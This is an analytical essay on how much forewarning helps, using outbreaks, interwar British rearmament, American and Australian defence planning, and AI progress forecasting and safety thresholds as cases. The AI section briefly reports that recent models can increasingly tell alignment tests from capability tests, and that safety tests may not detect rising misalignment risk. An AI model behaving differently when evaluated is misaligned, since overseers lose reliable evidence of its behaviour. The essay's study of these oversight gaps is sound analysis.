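Neither a few weeks' extra notice nor a faster vaccine does the other's job. Suppose health measures slow an outbreak after its detection, so that infections double every 20 days until a vaccine is ready. The total number of infections by then depends on both delays:

| Vaccine ready after detection | Detected at 2,300 infections | Detected at 79 infections |
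|---|---|---|
| 326 days | 186 million | 6.4 million |
| 100 days | 74,000 | 2,500 |

These figures are illustrative, and real outbreaks don't grow so steadily. Earlier detection cuts infections by a factor of 29 in either row. The faster vaccine cuts them by a factor of about 2,500 in either column, so it matters more in this example. But a country that buys only the vaccine capacity still has 29 times as many infections as one that buys both, and one that buys only the detection network still has millions. Detection becomes more important if health workers can stop the disease by tracing and isolating contacts, because finding it at 79 infections might end the outbreak before anyone needs a vaccine.

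The usefulness of standby capacity also depends on what monitoring finds. Vaccine makers can use a pathogen's genetic sequence to choose which prototype to adapt, but they can't make that choice from a report of unexplained pneumonia. Standby capacity in turn makes it cheaper to act on an uncertain warning. Starting work on a vaccine candidate after a doubtful signal costs far less than closing schools, so health agencies can begin the slowest part of the response while still checking whether the threat is real.

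When Sudan virus broke out in Uganda in 2022, there was no licensed vaccine for it, and the first experimental doses arrived 79 days after officials declared the outbreak. By then there were too few new cases to test whether the doses worked. Health agencies kept doses in the country afterwards, and when the virus returned in January 2025, vaccinators began a trial among patients' contacts four days after the declaration. The stored doses removed most of the delay, but vaccinators still had to wait for a laboratory to identify the virus and for health workers to find the people who might have caught it.

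## Defence planning that counted on years of warning

Governments have also relied on forewarning in defence, where adversaries can hide their preparations and react to those of others. Britain from 1919, Australia from the 1970s and the United States from 1990 all assumed they would have years of warning before a major war. They kept forces too small to fight one immediately and planned to expand them once warned. Only Britain then had to fight such a war, so its record is the fullest test of this kind of plan.

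### Britain's Ten Year Rule

In August 1919 the British Cabinet told the armed services to budget on the assumption that the empire would "not be engaged in any great war during the next ten years". Peden (2009) explains in *Retrenchment and rearmament, 1919–1939* that this Ten Year Rule was meant to help the chancellor of the exchequer balance the budget. The First World War had raised the annual interest on government debt from about £20 million to more than £300 million, according to Duncan Weldon's essay *The fourth arm of defence*, published by Engelsberg Ideas. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, told Parliament that only armaments could yield large savings.

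The assumption that there would be no major war for ten years owed a good deal to the shortage of money, but it was also a good forecast, and would have been right if made at any time up to the summer of 1929. In 1928, however, Winston Churchill, then chancellor, persuaded the government's main defence committee to restart the ten years every day until the Foreign Office or the Chiefs of Staff thought otherwise. Someone following the rule in 1931 would have expected no major war before 1941.

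During Churchill's five years at the Treasury, defence spending fell from about 3% of national income to 2.7%. Ferris (1989), in *The Triumph of Treasury Control and the Ten-Year Rule, 1925–26*, found that Churchill reduced the services' budgets far less than his predecessors had between 1921 and 1924, or than his successors did between 1929 and 1932. He also cut the services' plans for expansion rather than their existing strength. Ferris argues that the Ten-Year Rule had little effect on the services before 1924, and that the Treasury began using it to control them only between 1924 and 1926. Some of the deepest cuts therefore came before the rule mattered much, and others came during the slump, so Britain would probably have cut its forces heavily without any theory about warning.

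Japanese expansion in Asia gave the first warning and led the Cabinet to drop the rule in early 1932, though ministers added that this must not "be taken to justify an expanding expenditure" during an economic crisis. The change attracted so little notice that the historian Stephen Roskill, quoted by the Lowy Institute, says the rule quietly lapsed in November 1933. By 1934 the government regarded Germany as the main danger. Gibbs's *Grand Strategy*, the British official history, dates the first programme for repairing the services' deficiencies to 1933–34 and the first defence white paper to March 1935. Large-scale rearmament began with that white paper, and the Treasury accepted at the same time that it would have to borrow.

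Published figures for these years conflict, so the following all come from Weldon's essay:

| Financial year | Spending on the services | Share of national income |
|---|---|---|
| 1932–33 | Just over £100 million | – |
| 1934–35 | £113.9 million | 2.8% |
| 1937–38 | £262 million | 5.5% |
| 1938–39 | £382.5 million | 7.7% |

The Cabinet dropped the rule about seven and a half years before war broke out in September 1939. If the white paper marks the decision to rearm, the government took three of those years to decide and had four and a half left to rearm.

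Britain had enough time to build up its air defences. During the Munich crisis of September 1938, only six of the 26 fighter squadrons available for home defence had the most modern aircraft, and London had about a third of the anti-aircraft guns and searchlights that planners thought it needed. A year later the air force had 39 fighter squadrons, 26 of them with modern aircraft, and a working chain of radar stations. The army needed longer. In December 1937 the Cabinet had ranked fighting alongside European allies last among its priorities, and it reversed that decision only in February 1939. According to Peden's *Problems of Setting Strategic Priorities*, the force that Britain sent to France was still far from ready in 1940.

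The usual verdict that the rule left Britain unprepared seems too harsh for the 1920s. Australia's Chief of Army repeated that verdict in a speech published by the Australian Army (2026), tracing the disaster at Dunkirk to a decade of optimism. But Ferris's findings suggest that the rule did less damage than its reputation implies, and a fighter bought in 1925 would have been obsolete by 1939 anyway. Peden warns against judging the policies of the 1920s by what happened later.

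The verdict is fairer for the years from 1932 to 1935, when ministers accepted that the danger had risen but put off most of the spending. They had reasons too, since the slump had just forced Britain off the gold standard. Gibbs argues that the prime ministers of the later 1930s, Stanley Baldwin and Neville Chamberlain, went along with a strong national mood and did not deceive the country. If so, other leaders might not have decided to rearm much sooner.

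Money saved on defence in the 1920s could not have made up for the delay. Britain had spent it on debt interest, social programmes and tax cuts, and by the late 1930s money was not the main constraint. The Treasury worried more about running out of workers and factories. Peden adds that rearmament took industry away from exports and drew in imports, and that by the summer of 1939 the strain was so great that the government considered almost wartime controls over private investment. Even so, aircraft output in the first half of 1939 was nearly four times the level of a year earlier. Late spending could therefore achieve a lot, but mainly in industries that had already been expanding for several years.

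### American plans to rebuild from nothing

On 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush announced a new defence strategy for the end of the Cold War. American intelligence agencies had concluded that Soviet forces would need at least one to two years to regain the ability to attack across Europe or fight a global war. Tritten (1991), in *America's New National Security Strategy*, reports that planners therefore assumed two years' warning of such a war. The United States would use that time for "reconstitution", which meant creating new factories, weapons and units almost from nothing.

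Defence spending would fall by about 25%. Tritten gives the likely reductions:

| Forces | Before | Planned | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active army divisions | 18 | 12 | 33% |
| Reserve army divisions | 10 | 6, plus 2 skeleton divisions | 20–40% |
| Air force fighter wings | 36 | 26 | 28% |
| Strategic bombers | 268 | 181 | 32% |
| Navy ships | 545 | 451 | 17% |
| Marines | 196,000 | 160,000 | 18% |

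The government intended to disband most of the surplus units rather than move them into the reserves, so it would have had to recruit and train their replacements from scratch. To keep that possible, it planned to protect the defence industry, stockpile critical materials, and preserve its alliances and its lead in important technologies.

The two-year figure was optimistic as a lead time. It was the intelligence agencies' estimate of how long the Soviet Union would take to rebuild its forces, and the United States would get all of that time only if it noticed the buildup on the first day and decided at once to respond. If noticing and deciding took six months each, a two-year Soviet buildup would leave the United States one year to rebuild its own forces, and a one-year buildup would leave none. The estimate also assumed that Soviet forces would go home and no longer outnumber NATO's in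 Europe, that the Soviet Union would stay preoccupied with its own affairs, and that Western intelligence would keep working well.

In *Reconstitution*, an American study from the period, Hardy made two objections to the plan. The first was that modern weapons take years to produce, so the government would have to act decisively long before any conflict. Hardy thought it would not, because the country had never been politically able or willing to prepare for war in peacetime, and had entered both world wars late. The second was that thousands of contractors were already leaving the defence business, so the industrial base the plan depended on was breaking up.

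The first objection is strong. Studies of investment lags have found that new industrial plants take about two years to build, so a country starting from nothing might have its factories ready just as the war began. The second is less certain, because the United States kept large standing forces through four decades of the Cold War, so it could evidently prepare in peacetime once it had accepted that a threat existed. Hardy doubted that it would accept this early enough, and the world wars are reasonable evidence for that doubt.

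Tritten (1991) wrote in *America Promises to Come Back* that the policy's success depended on Soviet behaviour, Congress, the allies, intelligence and industry. He thought the policy might be useful even if industry could not deliver. That would be true if the Soviet Union never rebuilt its forces, and the Soviet Union ceased to exist two months after the study appeared. The warning never came, so nobody found out whether the United States would have acted on it or how long rebuilding American forces would have taken.

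### Australia's ten years

Australia based its assumption of long warning on geography and on the military equipment that other countries in the region had. *The Challenge of Warning Time in the Contemporary Strategic Environment* (Dibb and Brabin-Smith, 2021) traces the assumption to planning documents of the early 1970s. A review that Dibb led in 1986 concluded that a regional power would need at least ten years to develop the capacity to threaten Australia. The government's 1987 white paper explained that no country in the region had the ships, aircraft and transportable troops for a major assault. Such forces were expensive, took years to train and were hard to hide, so Australia would notice a build-up before an attack.

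The government therefore planned to keep a core force that could deal with smaller threats, such as raids on northern settlements. The Strategist's *The long arc of Australian defence strategy* describes how Australia would use the decade of warning to expand that force. Britain's Ten Year Rule had simply assumed peace. The Australian plan was more careful in one respect, because its planners identified what would have to change before a large attack became possible and knew roughly where to look for those changes.

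The government spent less than even this plan required. The Dibb review recommended spending about 3% of GDP on defence, and the white paper promised between 2.6% and 3%. According to Parliament of Australia's *The Defence of Australia (1987 Defence White Paper)*, spending was 2.5% in 1987–88 and 2.3% in 1988–89. The share of the defence budget spent on major equipment fell from 27.1% to 21.8% in two years. Dibb and Brabin-Smith later defended the policy as right for its time, but acknowledged in The Strategist's *Why defence warning time requires urgent attention* that it left a modest force at low readiness, with little capacity for sustained operations.

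In July 2020 the Australian government abandoned the assumption that it would have years of warning. The Department of Defence's *2020 Defence Strategic Update* explains that other countries in the region had acquired more powerful forces and could deploy them faster, so Australia could no longer count on having time to adjust gradually. The government still thought a major war unlikely, but it planned to invest about A$270 billion in equipment and other capabilities over ten years, compared with A$195 billion in its 2016 plan.

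The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Strategic Review* (2023), an independent review, reached the same conclusion. It described an invasion as a remote possibility, but said that an enemy with long-range missiles could attack Australia or its shipping without landing troops. It replaced the single ten-year horizon with three planning periods: 2023 to 2025 for the most urgent work, 2026 to 2030, and 2031 onwards.

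Progress since then has been slow. The Australian Department of Defence's *2026 National Defence Strategy* (2026) adds A$53 billion over ten years, with A$14 billion of it, or about 26%, in the first four. According to Perth USAsia Centre's *The 2026 National Defence Strategy* (2026), the total defence budget for those four years is less than 0.4% higher than the government had already planned. The improved force that Australia meant to have by the end of 2025 is now due between mid-2026 and mid-2028. Nuclear-powered submarines, the largest purchase, will not enter service until the 2030s.

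### Did the warning vanish, or did nobody use it?

Australian ministers have disagreed about whether the change could have been foreseen. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Speech* (2020), the defence minister said that the region had deteriorated in ways nobody could have predicted four years earlier. ANU National Security College's *This is a big step forward on defence for Australia* reports that in April 2026 Richard Marles, a later defence minister, said the trends had been evident for a decade. Both statements refer to 2016, when a white paper implied that a major attack was unlikely for another 20 years.

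Some critics thought the warning had come much earlier. The Strategist's *Strategic risk in the new era* (2017) argues that the signs were clear by 2009 and visible a decade before that. Ten years of warning starting in 2009 would have run out by 2020, when the government announced that it could no longer rely on having that long. Even counted from the announcement, the ten years will end in 2030, before the submarines arrive.

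The 1987 white paper said the warning would come when another country in the region acquired the means to attack Australia, which was then supposed to expand its forces. China acquired those means over many years, largely in public. By that standard, Australia received most of its warning but did not expand as planned. Its planners had not set a trigger, such as a number of foreign ships or missiles at which expansion would begin, so each year's growth in China's forces could look too small to justify a large change of policy.

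Some evidence suggests that the assumption had gone out of use by then. The 2017 article says that the government explicitly rejected warning time in its 2000 white paper, as it turned to operations further from home and relied more on the United States. Another retrospective, The Strategist's *Reflections on the Defence of Australia, 1987 (part 2)*, says that Australia was in warning time "on a variety of fronts" just when the concept had disappeared from its white papers. However, officials in 2020, and Dibb and Brabin-Smith, describe the assumption as continuing until then. If the critics are right, Australia kept the small force that the assumption had justified but stopped looking for the signs that would have shown the assumption no longer held.

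But some of the warning did disappear. Once another country has the ships and missiles, only its intention to use them can still change. Dibb and Brabin-Smith (2017) had already written in *Australia's management of strategic risk in the new era* that future warning would have to rest more on judging motives and less on counting weapons. A government can change its mind within months, and outsiders can easily misread it. Warning from a rival's military build-up is therefore available only once, and a country that lets it pass without acting cannot expect a second such warning ten years later.

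### Surprise despite warning

The political scientist Richard Betts examined surprise attacks in a 1982 book. Dibb and Brabin-Smith, summarising it in The Strategist, write that somebody in the system has nearly always raised the alarm, and that surprise happens mainly because political leaders do not believe the intelligence or do not react to it quickly enough. Betts advised governments to expect to be surprised.

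Sensible leaders can fail in this way because an army is harder to monitor than a volcano. An opponent planning an attack has every reason to hide it. In Lorden's formula, the shortest possible detection delay depends on how much information the observations carry, and an opponent can try to keep that amount close to zero. An order to attack is easier to hide than large purchases. A cyberattack may come with no visible preparation, and the victim may not notice it at first.

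Signals that do get through are usually ambiguous. Troops gathering near a border may be preparing for war, taking part in an exercise or trying to frighten a neighbour into concessions, and their government may not have decided which. An intelligence agency could then report the facts correctly and still be unable to say whether an attack is coming. Better satellites would not help much with this, whereas each new observation of an asteroid brings astronomers closer to knowing whether it will hit Earth.

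Acting on the warning can also cause the war. If one country mobilises its reserves in self-defence, its neighbour may think it is preparing to attack and strike first. In 1914 Germany declared war on Russia two days after Russia ordered general mobilisation. Leaders may therefore have good reason to hesitate before mobilising, though the delay leaves them exposed if the warning is true. Evacuating people near a volcano does not carry this risk, because an unnecessary evacuation wastes money and reduces public trust somewhat but does not make an eruption more likely.

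This is a reason to choose, in peacetime, some responses that are quick but not threatening. Dispersing aircraft, filling fuel stores and recalling key staff are less alarming than sending divisions to a border. Dibb and Brabin-Smith recommend a "surge capacity", the ability to move quickly to higher readiness and stay there. They also recommend an intelligence officer whose only job is to watch for signs of attack and who can reach senior ministers directly. Ministers would then hear warnings sooner, but if Betts is right about the main cause of surprise, that would not be enough, because they would still have to believe the warnings.

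A government that prepares earlier still has to predict which war to prepare for. Australia is now shaping its forces around the threats that it considers most serious. Mick Ryan, a retired major general, told a parliamentary inquiry that no democracy has ever predicted its next war. In the Parliament of Australia's *Progress on the transformation to an integrated focused force*, he recommends a balanced force that would leave the government more options when it is surprised. Britain partly attempted this in 1937. Peden credits the Cabinet's priorities that year with leaving it free to expand the army once air defence was secure. Those priorities also meant that the army was not ready when the war began.

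### When preparation makes war less likely

A strong army may prevent a war, because a potential attacker can see it and may decide that an attack would fail. Advance military spending can therefore lower the probability of the catastrophe itself, whereas a stock of vaccine reduces the damage from an epidemic but does not prevent one. Deterrence works during the calm years, when a country with a reactive strategy would not yet have bought anything.

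Dibb and Brabin-Smith distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens the attacker's own territory, from deterrence by denial, which threatens only the forces that carry out the attack and the bases that support them. They think Australia could not credibly threaten to punish a country as large as China, but could afford enough long-range missiles to make an attack on Australia very difficult. They argue that the more confidence a country has in deterrence by denial, the less it depends on responding early to a warning.

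The earlier illustration, in which a funder chooses between buying protection now and waiting for a dangerous episode, can show how much this matters. There, *r* was the interest rate, *K* the cost of protection, *s* the yearly chance that an episode begins, *V* the loss from a catastrophe, and *D(W)* the extra chance of catastrophe in an episode if protection arrives late. Now suppose that having the protection in place also prevents a share *d* of episodes. If *P* is the chance of catastrophe in an episode even with protection, waiting is worthwhile only if, roughly,

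*rK > s × (D(W) + d × P) × V.*

With the same figures as before and a nine-month window, if buying early prevents one episode in five, waiting is the better choice only when the cost exceeds about 6% of *V*, up from 0.75%. For a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, this threshold rises from about $7.5 billion to about $60 billion. Most of the benefit of buying early now comes from preventing episodes. A faster response cannot replace that benefit, because it begins only after deterrence has failed.

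Early preparation can also make dangerous episodes more common, because a rival may see the new forces as a threat and build up its own. In that case *d* is negative. In the same example, an increase of only about 3% cancels the whole advantage of preparing early. With a five-year window the figure is about 18%, because a country that would be slow to respond gains more from having its forces ready. Judging from these invented numbers, a government should care a great deal about how its rivals will interpret what it buys. Weapons that can defend a coastline but not invade a neighbour are less likely to provoke them, which is another argument for denial.

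Plans to build forces later can deter only some opponents. British ministers hoped that their country's economic strength, which they called the "fourth arm of defence", would discourage Germany from starting a long war. To deter the Soviet Union, the American strategy of 1990 similarly relied largely on the ability to create new forces if needed. Such plans might deter an attacker that expects a long war, but one that expects to win in a few weeks will care mainly about the forces it would meet on the first day. Standby vaccine plants do not have this disadvantage, because the timing of an outbreak does not depend on how quickly they can start production.

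Forces that exist only on paper are weak deterrents. According to the Australian Army speech, Britain's plan to deter Japan by sending a fleet to its naval base at Singapore lost its effect as the fleet declined, though the base remained. In Europe, Peden writes, Britain's small army handicapped its diplomacy in 1938 and 1939 and discouraged potential allies. Waiting to enlarge the army may therefore have made war more likely as well as leaving Britain less ready for it. In March 1939 Chamberlain doubled the number of part-time army divisions from 13 to 26, partly in the hope of deterring Hitler, but war followed within six months. Hitler may have been impossible to deter by then, or the new divisions may have come too late to have an effect.

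Dibb and Brabin-Smith expect at least some warning even now. They want Australia to buy missiles and munitions in advance, because these take a long time to obtain, and to leave other forces at lower readiness until there are signs of danger. They do not propose keeping enough forces permanently ready to defeat any attack, which would be very expensive.

### What waiting saved

These three cases are a poor guide to how often such assumptions fail. Historians remember the Ten Year Rule because a world war followed it. A country that assumed ten years of peace and got fifty would attract less attention, as would one that kept a large army for decades against an attack nobody was planning. The cases show how a plan to rebuild can go wrong, but a fair estimate of how often it does would require a list of all governments that made such plans, including those whose assumptions proved right.

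The savings could be large. Britain spent about 2.7% of national income on defence in the ten years before 1932. Spending 5.5% instead, as it did in 1937–38, would have cost roughly an extra 28% of one year's national income over the decade, much of it for ships and aircraft that would have been out of date by 1939. In Australia, each year at 2.3% of GDP instead of the recommended 3% freed 0.7% of GDP for other uses, and no major attack came in the 33 years between the 1987 white paper and the end of the assumption. A 25% cut in the American budget saves one year of the old budget every four years, and the global war that the planners had in mind never came.

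Smaller forces do not explain why those years were peaceful, and Australia and Britain might have made the savings with less risk. Australia could have kept its small force in the 1990s and begun expanding in 2009. Britain could have kept the cuts of the 1920s and begun serious rearmament in 1932 instead of 1935. In 1932 it had many unemployed workers, and extra orders would have disrupted its exports less than they did in 1938. Whether rearming earlier would have saved money overall depends on whether a stronger Britain would have prevented the war or only fought it better, which historians cannot test.

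## AI development as a test of forewarning

Most of the debate about waiting concerned AI, and seven years of evidence from AI development have accumulated since. In September 2019 Hanson expected human-level AI to be at least a century away and thought people would see it coming. AI researchers usually estimated 40 or 50 years, but Hanson distrusted those estimates because a survey that asked when most people would lose their jobs got dates about twice as far away. He also told AI Impacts that the boom of the 2010s resembled those of the 1930s, 1960s and 1990s, when impressive demonstrations had also persuaded people that thinking machines were close.

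People don't agree on what would count as human-level AI, so nobody can strictly call the forecast of a century wrong yet. But forecasts are now much shorter. The average forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, fell from about 50 years to about five within a five-year period, according to Ord, and many people known for expecting a long wait now say 10 or 20 years.

A reactive strategy requires people to see progress as it happens and to revise their expectations early enough to prepare. With AI, people have done the second much less well than the first.

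### Progress in plain view

Hanson's expectation that AI would not arrive without warning has held up fairly well. Developers release new models every few months, and outside groups test them and publish the scores. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it found that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. That trend sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration in three of four measures, while the fourth still fitted a straight line.

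People took longer to believe that AI progress had sped up than to measure it. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He recalls that in early 2025 nobody could be sure the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had corrected this by the end of 2025, about 20 months after Epoch AI's index began rising faster.

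Todd's other mistake was to misread the scores. The early progress was visible, but it looked too small to matter. Suppose a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months. After two and a half years it reaches 64%. Someone who saw only the first two results, 2% and 4%, and expected another two points every six months would have predicted 12%.

### What forecasters expected

Todd compared forecasts from AI researchers, company leaders, the public, himself and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Nearly all of them expected too little:

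| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
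| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from a survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024. A government relying on it would have expected about 30 years' notice but had 21 months. Todd did little better, giving a 7% chance that the event would happen by the end of 2027.

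These tests mostly have clear right answers, and AI has improved fastest on tasks of that kind. METR's *Notes* page reports a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular programming test. Forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The forecasting record is therefore worst for technical ability, but technical ability matters most for a risk that depends on what the systems can do.

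Company leaders were the only group that mostly overestimated AI progress, and only slightly. Todd thinks that anyone who read their six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have done well. But these leaders profit when people believe that AI is advancing quickly, so outsiders had good reason to discount the most accurate forecasts available, which made those forecasts less useful as warnings.

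Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, a milestone expected in 30 months would take about 46, so a planner would have been ready about 16 months too soon. That wastes some money, but it is a much smaller error than expecting 2054.

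### Three months from calm to alarm

Even specialists who updated their forecasts every quarter changed their minds late. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will automate the work of AI companies. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the three wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines "haven't changed much".

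Forecasts changed sharply in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected such AI soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The November update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

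The main cause was METR's 11-week inspection of AI research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4% under their most aggressive model.

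If the new forecast is right, the lead time from its publication is between two and 14 months. That might be enough time to improve a company's security, but it would be far too little for the kind of alignment research that Dai thought might take a century.

The forecast could still be wrong because the evidence for it is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread open since 2024, nostalgebraist suggests a less alarming explanation. OpenAI's models began improving roughly twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them heavily to reason,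 and Anthropic's made a similar jump in late 2025. Anthropic may have reached the same one-off improvement later, in which case AI's help with research explains less of its models' faster progress.

### Reading a sudden break in the data

A second signal arrived later in November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before it is trained to be an assistant. OpenAI published this figure for 13 models, measured on its own computer code. In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

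Although a break that large looks like a signal a monitoring system should catch, a forum user called gw argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that widely known facts explain most of it. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. If so, the old rate was unusually low and the new one will not last. Two broader indices of capability show no such break, which puzzles METR's researchers. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports their tentative explanation, that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

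The next few models will help settle this. If the loss goes back to falling slowly, gw was probably right. But a funder who waits to find out uses up lead time that may be short.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Officials who act on thin evidence may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared or too late to do anything. Governments face the same choice with volcanoes and asteroids, but they can usually agree on what the instruments measure, whereas experts can look at the same curve of AI progress and disagree about whether anything unusual has happened.

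### What visible progress did achieve

Hanson thought useful work would begin once people could see real systems, and much of it did. METR could not have spent 11 weeks in 2019 measuring how much AI helped AI researchers, because there was almost nothing to measure. Much of the evidence on how models misbehave comes from tests of models that nobody could have described then. Money spent in 2019 on detailed plans for today's systems might well have gone to the wrong problems, as Ord's point about nearsightedness suggests.

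Attention to the risks also grew afterwards. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that much faster progress since about the summer had helped convince him that capabilities must advance more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up.

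But some of the people now doing this work were available only because others had started early. Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments are keen to employ them. If it took ten years to build and the need comes in 2027, then Hanson's rule implies that work should have started in 2017, yet in 2019 he said it was too early.

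The employees' statement also suggests that the effort came late. It warns that the world still lacks the technical and governance tools to slow development across the industry, while the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. One signatory wants people to build those tools before they need them, which amounts to paying for standby capacity.

### Capability thresholds as triggers

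AI companies use a version of a reactive strategy. Their safety frameworks list abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or automating AI research. The companies test each new model for these abilities, and the frameworks require stricter security or misuse safeguards when a model reaches a set level. Anthropic explained in October 2025 that its policy had so far come into force mainly because of the risk of misuse, but that it also included commitments on misalignment, where the model's own behaviour is the danger, for future models above a capability threshold.

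Tying heavy protection to test results saves its cost for models that don't need it. This works only if the tests detect a dangerous ability in time and the protection is ready before the danger arrives. Suppose a company tests its models every three months and needs six months to build a safeguard. A model might reach the level that triggers this work just after a test and go undetected for three months, so the company has to set the trigger nine months' worth of progress below the dangerous level. If progress then doubles in speed, the model covers that distance in four and a half months, and the safeguard arrives four and a half months late.

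Unlike Dutch planners, who cannot stop the sea from rising, an AI company can stop developing more powerful models. If it promises not to train or release them until the safeguards are ready, it has as much lead time as it needs to respond to the risks from its own models. However, The Next Web (2026) reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Anthropic can still choose to pause, but it must again make that decision under pressure, which triggers are supposed to prevent.

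A company could reasonably argue for dropping such a promise because its pause does nothing about its rivals' models and may let a less careful developer take the lead. The employees' statement describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's game faced a similar temptation, and their promises failed when the threshold was uncertain. But if a company was always likely to abandon its promise under competition, outsiders should never have counted on that promise for protection.

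### Whether the tests would notice

According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR reviewed the first two. In October it published its review of the misalignment section and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was probably low as of July. METR based this judgment mainly on the models' limited abilities. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

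That is a serious weakness in a reactive strategy, because a test that gives a reassuring result whether or not the danger has risen provides no warning. Reassurance based on the models' limited ability also stops being justified as they improve.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this on 5 November, 16 weeks later. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in that time as it would have made in about 32 weeks at the old pace. An early warning threshold should lie well below the point of danger, so a delay of this size need not be disastrous, but it uses up much of the margin that the threshold was supposed to provide.

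METR had raised a related concern earlier in the year, when its review of the February report found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. An outsider would struggle to settle the disagreement because, as METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Hanson's idea of a tracking system that would show everyone when to start is hard to put into practice when most of the best evidence is confidential.

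AI models are also becoming harder to measure in general. A METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describes this problem for the abilities that matter in AI research, which are also growing quickly. Researchers also found, in work from November 2026 listed in METR's *Notes*, that recent models can increasingly distinguish tests of alignment from tests of capability. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

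In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed its higher threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with the judgement but doubted that tests for such abilities would reveal a sudden jump in advance. These tests are most useful if ability rises gradually, so that one model comes close to the threshold before another crosses it.

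More realistic tests tend to take longer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This is better evidence than a written exam, but the results appeared in February 2026 and concerned models from mid-2025. Companies had released newer models by then, so the trial provided only indirect evidence about the current risk.

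### Reporting what has already gone wrong

State laws add another kind of monitoring. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act will require them to report within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

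The deadlines resemble the notification step of the 7-1-7 target for outbreaks, but they don't speed up detection, which accounted for most of the delay in Uganda's 2022 outbreak. A company that takes two months to notice a problem still complies if it reports the problem within 72 hours of noticing it.

Incident reports are most useful if Hanson is right that AI problems start small. Regulators could then see the same failure at several companies and act before it became dangerous. They would learn little from the reports about a danger that first appears at full size. An annual audit could reveal weaknesses before any incident, but models can improve a great deal between audits.

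### How much time a response buys

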